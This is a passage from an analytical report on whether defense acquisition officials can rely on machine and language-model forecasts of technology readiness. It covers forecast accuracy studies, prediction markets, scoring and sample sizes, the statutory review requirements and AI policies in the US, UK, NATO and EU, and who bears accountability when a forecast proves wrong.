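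The 14% figure may not be very stable. Mullins applied the 30% rule to 435 forecasts from 16 documents, all with horizons of at least ten years, and found no decline in accuracy at longer horizons.

| Length of forecast | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% |

The technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time. The success rate could be similar for short and long forecasts partly because the window for counting a forecast as correct widens with its length, from three years on either side for a ten-year forecast to nine for a thirty-year forecast.

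A milestone decision is closer to the deadline question than to the 30% rule, because a battery that arrives early causes no problem. The rule counts a three-year forecast as wrong if the technology arrives more than about 11 months early or late, so the 38–39% success rate for short forecasts is too pessimistic a guide to whether a technology will be ready in time. But the decision authority also needs a specific battery pack to work in a specific aircraft, which is a harder test than whether such a system exists anywhere in the world.

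Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would. The same group checked 1,055 forecasts in a larger study for the Pentagon. Forecasts from numeric trends again did better than those from opinion, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). These results are mildly encouraging for extrapolating cost and performance trends.

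The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody assigned methods to questions at random. In Mullins, quantitative trend forecasts succeeded 48% of the time and expert forecasts 16%, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. The experts' low success rate may therefore reflect a bad report rather than a bad method. For instance, the report predicted that the military would have a light personal rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in service since 1942.

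### The SciCast forecasting market

Anyone who scores old forecasts has to guess what the forecasters meant. Writing precise questions in advance, collecting probabilities, and waiting for the outcomes reduces this guesswork. IARPA, which had funded FUSE, did this from June 2013 to June 2015 in its Forecasting Science and Technology (ForeST) program. IARPA's *ForeST* lists George Mason University, SRI International and BAE Systems as the main contractors. George Mason ran the public forecasting website, SciCast.

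IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, a program summary, reports more than 10,000 participants and more than 700 questions. Far fewer people were probably active, because slides from George Mason University (2015) give about 200 forecasts a day, or about one per registered user every 50 days. Some questions came from FUSE technology, so machines found some of the topics and people supplied the probabilities.

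SciCast was a prediction market in which people mostly bet points instead of money. It displayed a current probability for each question, and a participant who disagreed could move it. In the usual version of the rule that SciCast used, the logarithmic market scoring rule, a participant who moves a probability from *p* to *q* receives

*b* × ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens, and *b* × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not,

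where *b* sets the size of the stakes. With *b* at 100, someone who moves the battery's chance from 50% to 70% gains about 34 points if it arrives on time and loses about 51 if it does not. The move is worth making only for a person who thinks the chance is above about 60%, and it pays best on average for one who believes exactly 70%. Participants therefore do best by reporting what they really think. As SRI's *Crowdsourcing Program Tests Combined Opinions of Scientists and Technology Enthusiasts* explains, people with more correct forecasts also gained more influence over later questions, which a plain average of opinions would not give them.

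Participants could also link questions. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) describes how a Bayesian network can keep such links consistent. If people believed the battery depended on a new factory, bad news about the factory would automatically lower the battery's probability. This is useful for a weapon program because its technologies rarely succeed or fail independently.

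IARPA, which funded SciCast, reports that independent testing found its accuracy up to 40% better than existing benchmarks. The summary doesn't identify the testers or the benchmarks. The 40% figure is also the best comparison, and the summary gives no average. The result is promising, but hard to rely on without those details.

The questions were also mostly short-term. One asked whether a research program would enter its next phase by June 2015, and another asked about the launch price of Google Glass. When SciCast launched in January 2014, George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014) gave a longer-term example, whether Amazon would use drones for commercial package delivery by the end of 2017. The market put the probability slightly above 50%, but the program ended two and a half years before anyone could score that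 forecast.

### Language models against skilled forecasters

Researchers now run similar contests between people and language models, and the models have improved quickly. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark consisting only of questions whose answers nobody yet knew, which avoids leakage. At the time, the best models did worse than superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for the comparison, each superforecaster and member of the public answered 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. Professionals were still well ahead on the forecasting platform Metaculus in early 2025. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites the platform's report on that quarter, whose title includes "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots".

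In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. Other results soon came in ahead of that schedule. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters. On September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth. It would now be wrong to assume that a skilled person beats the best AI systems on ordinary forecasting questions.

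Parity here means that the scores are statistically indistinguishable, which depends partly on the number of questions. *Telling the Future*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares tournament wins to exhibition results. Some comparisons use few questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found only 48 questions in the Metaculus benchmarking series that allowed a comparison between models and people.

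Many ForecastBench questions also come from prediction markets, and the forecaster can see the market price. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 scored forecasts on such questions, calculates that a forecaster who simply copied the price would score 70.93 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that. The median of the superforecasters' forecasts, entered as a single forecaster, scored 4.67 points above the copier, and the best AI system scored 5.67 above, but neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for the number of entries tested. Much of a good score on these questions could therefore come from the price, which already contains other people's judgments. A forecaster asked whether a military battery pack will reach TRL 6 by 2029 would have no such price to copy, because no public market covers that question.

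Most of the subjects also have little to do with acquisition. *AIA Forecaster* mentions questions on chess ratings and podcast rankings. Questions that do concern technology cover short periods. All the questions in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup had to resolve by September. ForecastBench began in 2024, so nobody can score a ten-year question from it before 2034, and the parity result therefore includes no ten-year technology forecasts. Superforecasters also earned their reputation over short periods. Muehlhauser notes that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the best-known superforecasting study, looked one to six months ahead. Superforecasters' skill at ten years is mostly unproven, so matching them does not show that an AI can forecast that far ahead.

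Acquisition questions are also usually conditional. A research manager wants to know whether a chemistry will work if the office funds it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Today's systems are probably better, but experts at the institute would not guess whether these systems had caught up with an average smart person.

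### Scoring a 70% forecast

A ministry could keep its own record of forecast accuracy instead of relying on public contests. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. If the model gives the battery a 70% chance of arriving on time, the forecast scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if the battery does arrive on time and (0 − 0.7)², or 0.49, if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

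A single score provides almost no evidence of the model's quality, because both outcomes are quite likely under a 70% forecast. Over many such forecasts, a reviewer can check calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated model would average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If only 60% of the batteries arrived, the average would rise to 0.25, no better than always forecasting 50%. Forecasting 60% would have averaged 0.24. Ten percentage points of overconfidence therefore worsen the average by only 0.01, which is hard to detect when each individual score is either 0.09 or 0.49.

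A forecast can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 60% of all battery projects finish on time, a model that assigns every project a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them. A model's Brier score also improves when it separates likely successes from likely failures, which is one reason forecasters prefer the score to calibration alone. Two models' scores are hard to compare, though, unless both were tested on the same questions. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers usually adjust scores for difficulty and judge skill over many questions to reduce the role of luck.

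### Seventeen years of forecasts

How many questions would an acquisition office need? Suppose its model always says 70%, and the office wants to know whether the true rate is only 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of accusing a well-calibrated model (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of catching an overconfident one (the power). The standard formula gives the number of forecasts *n*:

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 172

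The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. An office that resolves ten forecasts a year would need about 17 years. It would detect gross overconfidence much sooner but would practically never detect small errors.

| True on-time rate when the model says 70% | Resolved forecasts needed | Years at ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | About 20 | 2 |
| 50% | About 44 | 4 to 5 |
| 60% | About 172 | 17 |
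| 65% | About 676 | 68 |

A few years of results can therefore be enough to identify a terrible model, but they are usually not enough to settle the smaller disputes that matter at a milestone. In the earlier example, where the threshold was 67%, lowering the forecast from 70% to 60% reversed the decision.

A real office would need longer to check its forecasts than the formula suggests. It would give different probabilities to different technologies, so only some of its forecasts would be at 70%. The outcomes would not be independent either, because one budget freeze or failed supplier can delay many projects at once. If the ten outcomes in each year had a correlation of just 0.1, the office would need nearly twice as many forecasts, or about 33 years' worth. Three-year forecasts also take three years to check, so an office that started in 2026 would get its first results in 2029 and its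 172nd in about 2046.

By then the office will have replaced the model many times, and one version's forecasting record is only weak evidence of how accurate the next will be. Testing a new version on old questions would be faster, but it brings back the risk of leakage.

The record of forecast results is also likely to be incomplete in a way that misleads. Work may stop on a technology that gets a low forecast, so results accumulate mainly for the technologies the model rated highly. A forecast can also affect its own outcome, since a project given a 70% chance of success may get the money it needs to succeed.

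Offices can shorten the wait somewhat. Ten offices that used the same model and asked comparable questions could pool their results and have 172 less than two years after the first forecasts came due. They could also forecast earlier steps. New Space Economy suggests that a forecast about 2040 should come with signs to look for in 2028, 2032 and 2036. For the battery, an office might forecast whether a single cell will be able to hold the required charge a year from now. That gives quicker feedback, though a model that predicts laboratory results well may still be poor at predicting how finished packs will perform.

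Without such measures, a forecast made in minutes takes years to check. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI system that took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance of halving US respiratory infections by 2040. As the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) points out, nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate unless it states something already known. A decision authority therefore has to act without knowing whether the forecast is accurate, and will rarely learn afterwards whether it deserved trust.

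Reviewers see only the occasional memorable case. If a model gives a battery a 70% chance of being ready on time and it is late, the official who relied on the model will look careless and the analyst who wanted to override it will look wise. But about three in ten batteries with that forecast would be late even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

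## What review must a forecast pass, and what do the rules say about AI?

Officials have to check a forecast before they know whether it is right, because most outcomes arrive too late to guide a milestone decision. US law requires two independent checks on major defense acquisition programs, the legal category for the most expensive weapons. The decision authority then approves or refuses the program. All three steps apply whether an engineer, a formula or a language model produced the forecast.

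| Check | Who does it | When | What it can block | Standing after the 2025 and 2026 reforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cost estimate | The director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), who conducts or approves it | Before full design (Milestone B) and before production (Milestone C) | Approval, until an estimate exists and the decision authority has considered it | Cost-estimation chapter still in the US Code in September 2026 |
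| Independent technical risk assessment | The secretary of defense, who conducts or approves it, in practice through the research and engineering side | Before Milestone B and before initial or full-rate production | Approval, until an assessment exists | Still in the US Code in August 2026 |
| Decision authority's approval | The under secretary, a service acquisition chief or a portfolio acquisition executive (PAE) | At each milestone | The program's next phase | Still in force, though PAEs now hold it for most Air Force programs |

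### The independent cost estimate

CAPE is an office under the secretary of defense, outside both the program and the military service that wants the weapon. The statute, as published on GovInfo, bars a decision authority from approving a major program's entry into full design or production without an independent estimate of its life-cycle cost. The estimate must cover the costs of development, purchase, construction and operation, including the trained people who will run and maintain the system. It must also identify alternatives that might reduce cost and risk.

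That section of the law requires the decision authority to have "considered" the estimate, but not to accept it. Suppose the program office estimates that the uncrewed aircraft will cost $4 billion and CAPE estimates $5 billion. The authority cannot proceed without CAPE's figure, but the section does not require it to use $5 billion in the baseline.

The director has other powers that make the higher figure harder to ignore. FedLexGraph's *Chapter 222*, a copy of the law on cost estimation, shows that the director may join the discussion of any gap between the two estimates, comment on flaws in a service's methods, and concur in the choice of estimate for the baseline. The power to criticize methods is probably the most useful against a bad machine forecast. If a service extended a five-year price record to predict the cost of battery cells in ten years, CAPE could object that five years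 of prices are almost no guide to costs that far ahead.

The director also has a right to any department records the office needs, including classified and proprietary ones. That right would cover an analyst's prompts to a language model and the model's answers, if the analyst saved them. It might not cover a vendor's training data, because it applies only to records and data in the department.

The same chapter requires that, as far as practicable, estimates rest on the actual costs of past work and give a high degree of confidence that the program will not need significant budget changes. A trend fitted to a cost record meets that standard more easily than a language model's probability. The documents that approve a baseline estimate must also discuss its risks, so there is an official place to record a wide range of possible costs.

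### Readiness dates fall between the two checks

An independent technical risk assessment must identify any critical technology or manufacturing process that has not been successfully demonstrated in a "relevant environment", according to CustomsMobile's copy of the statute, *Independent technical risk assessments*. Demonstration in a relevant environment is the test for technology readiness levels (TRLs) 5 and 6. Program managers separately arrange technology readiness assessments, which assign a TRL to each critical technology.

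Assessors have to report an immature technology, such as a battery pack at TRL 4 when the aircraft reaches Milestone B, but this statute lets the decision authority commit to the program anyway.

Neither check directly tests the claim that the battery pack has a 70% chance of reaching TRL 6 within three years. The risk assessors establish what engineers have demonstrated so far, and the cost estimators estimate what the program will cost. Both groups may well form a view on the date, since a delay would mean paying the design team for longer. But neither statute requires anyone to check how often the model's earlier 70% forecasts came true.

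The checks also come late. Until December 2024, both applied at Milestone A, before technology maturation begins. The amendment notes on GovInfo show that Congress then removed the technical assessment at Milestone A, and the same act narrowed the cost-estimate rule to the two later phases. If a research manager uses a machine ranking to choose a battery chemistry in 2026 and the program reaches Milestone B in 2030, the first independent review these statutes require would come four years after the forecast shaped the design. CAPE and the secretary may order a review sooner, but they don't have to.

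A program on the faster middle tier may never undergo either statutory check, because it has no Milestone B and is not legally a major defense acquisition program. Department policy may still call for a cost estimate. GAO found that some middle-tier programs started with immature technologies. These programs depended heavily on forecasts of readiness but received the least statutory review.

### What the decision authority has to weigh

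The decision authority has the strongest power of the three because a refusal stops the program. This official also approves the acquisition strategy, which must include a comprehensive approach to technical, cost and schedule risk, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a copy of the code with plain-language summaries. The measures for addressing these risks in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 322* include multiple design approaches, alternative designs with reduced performance, assessments by outside experts, and margins in the schedule and budget. The second aircraft design, with today's battery and a shorter range, is a reduced-performance alternative. Where practicable, the authority must also provide for competing prototypes, or at least one prototype, before Milestone B.

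These measures reduce the damage if the battery is late, but they do not make the 70% forecast more accurate. When nobody can check the forecast in time, reducing the damage may be more valuable than improving accuracy.

The recent reforms have left this structure in place. President Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 in mid-December 2025 (Field, 2025, *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA*). Many of its acquisition provisions write the administration's reforms into law, mainly to increase speed, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Yet the copy of the code that CustomsMobile checked on August 12, 2026 still requires the technical risk assessment, and PolicyRisk's copy still included the cost-estimation chapter on September 22. Both copies are unofficial. Practice could still change under the same statutes. *FY 2026 NDAA*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg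 Traurig, warns that some provisions must wait for new regulations, which can take two to four years or longer.

A PAE, who is responsible for delivering a whole portfolio quickly, now often decides whether a program in that portfolio may proceed. CAPE is as independent as before, but the official who considers its estimate now often has more to lose from a delay.

### Do the US rules on AI reach a forecasting tool?

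The Defense Department's definition of AI, which appears in GAO's October 14, 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence*, covers machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as "making predictions." The definition clearly includes a language model that forecasts battery readiness, but probably not a trend formula in a spreadsheet, which can be just as wrong. Rules that apply only to AI will therefore miss some machine forecasts.

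The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles apply to non-combat work as well as combat, so they cover a forecasting tool. Traceability is the most relevant here, because it means staff should be able to understand how a system was built and where its data came from. In May 2021 the deputy secretary reaffirmed the principles in a memo and added six tenets of Responsible AI, on governance, trust, the product life cycle, requirements, the wider research community and the workforce. MeriTalk reported that the memo also set up a working council of colonels or their civilian equivalents to coordinate the work.

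These documents apply widely but have little force. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, describes the 2021 text as a memo rather than a department instruction. An analyst who copies a chatbot's forecast date into a briefing chart may be acting against the spirit of the principles, but the principles include no review step at which anyone would stop the chart.

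Directive 3000.09 is more binding but doesn't apply to forecasting models. It concerns autonomy in weapon systems, and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive might cover the uncrewed aircraft if it carried weapons, but it would not cover the model that forecast its battery.

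The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how federal agencies use AI. Its strictest requirements, including testing before use, monitoring and human oversight, apply to "high-impact" systems, whose outputs are a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system that forecasts battery readiness would rarely qualify, even if billions of dollars depended on its forecast.

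M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI. Lugo and Davis (2026) explain in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* that it supports contract terms for continuing tests, agency-controlled evaluation data, and performance standards that a new version must meet before use. Such terms would suit an acquisition office whose supplier keeps replacing the forecasting model.

Both memoranda exempt national security systems. By law, these include systems that handle classified information and systems critical to military missions, but not routine business software such as payroll. A tool that reads public patents to help plan purchases might count as business software. If the office added classified intelligence about a rival's batteries, the same tool would become a national security system and the memoranda would no longer apply. Outsiders would struggle to tell which case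 applied. GAO notes that the Defense Department doesn't have to file the inventory of AI uses that other agencies submit.

### The January 2026 strategy and the authorization acts

In January 2026 Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy that prioritizes speed. According to GAO's summary, the strategy calls for an "AI first" force, sets new timelines for AI development, and directs the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect the mission. It also redefines part of Responsible AI to mean using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

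The strategy makes "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying models. A model can be free of political slant and still be overconfident about batteries, so an office choosing a forecasting tool would need a record of the tool's past probabilities, which a test of objectivity would not provide.

The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute. The board can therefore waive the department's own rules on testing and overseeing AI, but not the independent cost estimate or the technical risk assessment, which Congress wrote into law. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

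Congress has also started to add duties. The fiscal 2026 act directs the department to form a team that will develop a common framework for assessing AI models, due in June 2027. The framework could eventually cover a forecasting model, but approving the model would not amount to reviewing each forecast, since an accurate model can still be misapplied. For fiscal 2027, Bill Sponsor lists a House bill, H.R. 8800, and a Senate bill, S. 4784, both as reported from committee. Neither bill is binding unless it becomes law.

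### Human oversight in the Software Acquisition Pathway

The Software Acquisition Pathway is the department's main route for buying custom software. Lugo and Davis examined whether its rules tell a program office what to do when the software is AI. Their analysis covers buying AI products and does not address using AI to decide what to buy.

They devised a hypothetical program that would combine images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. They then followed it through the pathway's planning phase, looking for the documents and reviews the rules required. For comparison, they did the same for a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. An "explicit" rating meant the rules gave a direct mandate, role, trigger or content requirement. "Partial" meant relevant guidance existed but was too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" meant there was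 no meaningful guidance.

| Concern | Rating for the targeting program | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Where training data came from and how well people labeled it |
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | Little, if the office finds the separate guidance on testing AI |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Which data and model versions went into each release |
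| Management after delivery | Partial | When declining performance should trigger retraining |
| Human oversight | Partial | Which document must describe it and which review must check it |

The department has plenty of guidance on human oversight of AI, but the pathway does not require a document or review to apply it. A program manager must follow Responsible AI policy, but before the program moves from planning to execution, no fixed step confirms that operators can override the system. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with mandatory content on oversight.

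A mission planner using their comparison program can check a proposed flight against known inputs such as fuel, weight and weather, and the same inputs give the same route. The operator of the targeting system has to judge a probabilistic recommendation and recognize when conditions have changed too much to rely on it. Reviewing a trend forecast is roughly like the planner's task, because anyone with the cost record can redo the calculation, while reviewing a language model's forecast is closer to the operator's. The ordinary review that works for the trend formula may therefore be inadequate for the language model, even when both produce a 70% forecast for the same battery.

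The ratings are one acquisition professional's careful judgments, not measurements, and both programs were hypothetical. The documents date from November 2025, before the new AI strategy. Lugo and Davis caution that their findings may not apply to simpler office tools such as GenAI.mil, which the department obtained through commercial licenses. A forecast that an analyst gets from GenAI.mil would not go through the pathway, so it would lack even the pathway's partial controls on oversight.

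### What GAO found when it asked ten projects

GAO's October 2026 review shows how the Responsible AI guidance works in practice. Like the guidance, it covers AI products, including weapons and tools that identify targets, process surveillance data or support tactical decisions. GAO surveyed officials from ten components of the department about one project each. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the six tenets. But four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their systems in an operational environment.

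The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so the survey covered fewer than 3% of them. GAO selected the projects, and some were at an early stage, when requirements may still change. The survey's 40% figure for projects that depart from the tenets therefore can't be generalized to all of the department's AI projects. The answers do show that a project can proceed without aligned requirements, as one would expect of guidance that has no gate.

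The department authorized ten positions in 2023 for its Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help these projects, but had filled only three by February 2026. That would be 126 reported uses of AI per person, although the division mainly writes guidance and leaves the components to apply it. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the parent office was restructuring. That parent, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when it moved under the department's research and engineering chief.

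The working council from the 2021 memo also stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. Officials said other work, such as guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. During the gap, four components reported problems that more collaboration might have eased. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were incomplete.

The department's AI policy work has been delayed before. The DoD Office of Inspector General reported that two foundational AI policy documents were still drafts in June 2024, which left the AI office's responsibilities unclear to the rest of the department. In the new review, GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed with both recommendations. It had carried out neither by October 22,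 only eight days after publication.

The review contains no direct evidence about forecasting tools, but they probably get less attention than the surveyed projects. A forecast in a planning memo may be checked only by the analyst who asked for it, without the program office, written requirements and testers that a targeting system has.

The Defense Department may also be slow to learn from the AI tools it buys. In a separate review of AI purchases, GAO found that the agencies it examined, including the department, were not yet systematically collecting lessons learned. An office that found its forecasting tool overconfident would have no routine way to warn the next buyer.

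### The United Kingdom, NATO and the European Union

The United Kingdom's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout defence, including analysis and office work, so it covers forecasting tools more clearly than most of the US rules do. Teams must assess the ethical risks of their AI systems, and defence organizations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI ethics, whom an analyst with a forecasting tool could consult. JSP 936 is ministry policy rather than statute, and its reviews cover the system and its use but not whether a particular forecast, such as a 70% probability, is sound.

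In 2021, NATO allies agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Bias mitigation covers unwanted bias in AI systems and their data, not a reviewer's tendency to accept the output. The principles are a political commitment that each ally puts into practice through its own rules. NATO has no official who could stop a national program at a milestone over a forecast that can't be explained.

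The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing the reviewer's problem. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names as a particular concern for systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions. A machine forecast given to a decision authority is a recommendation of this kind.

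But Article 14 would not protect a defense ministry's decision, because the act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a company. A commercial forecasting tool that also had civilian customers would not be exempt in its civilian uses. Even then, Article 14 would rarely apply, because it covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or the control of critical infrastructure, and forecasting when a technology will mature is not on the list. A ministry could copy the article's wording into its own contracts, but a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still need a better review procedure to avoid it.

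## Who answers for a decision that rested on a machine forecast?

Suppose the portfolio acquisition executive (PAE) approves the uncrewed aircraft in October 2026, relying on the 70% forecast for the battery. The pack should reach TRL 6 by October 2029 but gets there in 2032, and the delay costs the program $150 million. People will ask who is accountable, which could mean any of three things. Authority to decide is the power to approve or refuse, which the PAE had. A duty to explain means having to give reasons to someone entitled to them, such as Congress, an auditor or a judge. Liability to sanction means that a person or company can be penalized, such as by dismissal or loss of a contract.

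Secretary Hegseth calls the portfolio acquisition executive the "single accountable official". That gives the executive the authority, but it doesn't specify who must explain the model's output or who bears the consequences if relying on it was careless. At a May 2025 hearing on the Pentagon's use of AI, Representative Don Bacon complained of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times.

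Even a sound 70% forecast allows for some failures, so the late battery does not prove that anyone made a mistake. An inquiry would have to establish what each person could have known in 2026 and what they could have done about it.

### What each party could have known and changed

Suppose the forecast came from a language model that had retrieved the supplier's optimistic press releases and a briefing with the program office's planned date. The analyst asked the question once and put 70% in a memo. The program manager turned that figure into "year three" on a schedule chart, and the PAE signed without funding the second aircraft design as a fallback.

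| Party | Could have known | Could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | How well the model had forecast in tests, but probably nothing about this use of it | The model and the warnings supplied with it |
| Office that chose the tool | Whether the vendor had a scored record of technology forecasts | The choice of tool and the contract terms |
| Analyst | Which documents the software retrieved, and whether rewording changed the answer | The question, the inputs and the caveats in the memo |
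| Program manager | That "year three" had started as a 70% chance | The date on the chart and the request for a fallback |
| PAE | That the schedule depended on an unfinished battery | The approval, the fallback and any further tests |

The office that chose the tool may have made the most serious mistake, and later reviewers would have had trouble seeing it. Rhombus Power, a defense AI company, sells a product called Guardian that helps build budgets at the Pentagon. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump's Defense Department* reports that the company's chief executive claimed about 25,000 of roughly 32,000 predictions from a separate product in 2023 were accurate. These weren't technology forecasts, and a buyer can't tell whether 78% accuracy is good without knowing the stated probabilities or how hard the questions were. POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors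 for a Firm Selling 'Predictive' AI*, a watchdog investigation, reports that the company's pitch to the military did not always match reality.

The PAE should have funded the fallback. On the figures in the earlier example, it was worth funding even if the 70% forecast was perfectly calibrated, so the mistake had nothing to do with AI. But the program manager shares the responsibility, because he or she left the 30% chance of a late battery off the chart, though the PAE could have asked for that figure.

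### The moral crumple zone

An inquiry might not divide the blame carefully. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car that crumples to protect the driver, except that here the human absorbs the blame and the technology keeps its reputation.

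One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and took much of the blame, although the designers had given them a misleading display.

The comparison only partly fits the battery case. The reactor operators had to act quickly on what the panel displayed. A PAE usually has months and can order a test or refuse to sign, so it is harder to argue that the PAE lacked control. The extra time helps less in judging the forecast, since evidence that the model is overconfident may take years to accumulate. The analyst and the program manager are more at risk of being blamed unfairly, because their names are on the memo and the chart even though neither chose the tool or approved the program.

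### Does a human signature excuse a bad tool?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made entirely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight, for instance that officials understand the output.

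Green argues all of these policies assume reviewers can catch a tool's errors, when the evidence suggests they often can't. The promise of review makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. If the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, so the people who chose the tool escape scrutiny. Green would require an agency to justify using the tool at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

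His argument is strongest against the office that chose the tool. An office with no record of the tool's accuracy could defend buying it by saying that a senior official approves every program anyway. The argument applies less well to the PAE's signature. Decision authorities approved programs long before language models existed, so nobody introduced the signature to make a forecasting tool look safe.

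A further, practical reply to Green is that a named official with the power to refuse is the one party whom Congress, auditors and courts can question about the decision itself. Congress could summon the vendor's executives, but they could only explain the tool, not why the government relied on it. Tillipman makes a similar point about contract awards in *Abdicated Judgment*. An official can question human evaluators about their reasoning and tell them to reconsider, but may have neither the legal right nor the technical skill to examine a proprietary system that way. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main US rulebook for government purchasing, therefore lets the official who picks the winning bid use other people's analyses, but requires the choice to be that official's own documented judgment.

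This is a good reason to keep a named official, but it does not answer Green's objection that the official may miss the tool's errors. Green's proposal could be combined with the signature. The office that chose the forecasting tool would have to explain why it trusted the tool, and the PAE would have to explain the decision.

### Tracking and tracing

Naming an official does not guarantee that anyone had real control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. They developed the conditions mainly for autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, but both can apply to a forecast.

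The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the people responsible for it. Here, the system includes the reviewers as well as the software. If the battery's supplier goes bankrupt, the forecast should fall. A trend formula fitted to past prices would not reflect the bankruptcy until prices changed, but the system could still meet the condition if the analyst lowered the forecast by hand. The forecast should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. If the 70% rises because someone added the program office's planned date to the question, the forecast is tracking the office's hopes instead of facts about the battery. An analyst can test for both problems by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the model.

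The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands its capabilities and possible effects, and recognizes that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. In the battery case, the developer understands the model but may not know that anyone used it for this purpose. The PAE accepts responsibility but has seen only "year three". The analyst knows where the number came from but may think the program manager is responsible for it. The condition therefore fails even though five parties took part. It would have been met if, before signing, the PAE had learned how the model performed on earlier forecasts.

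### The Army evaluation that reached court

No public audit, bid protest or hearing appears to have examined a machine forecast of technology used in a defense acquisition decision. The closest case is TRAX International's lawsuit against the Army, which concerned the use of AI in an acquisition decision, but to assess bids rather than to forecast technology.

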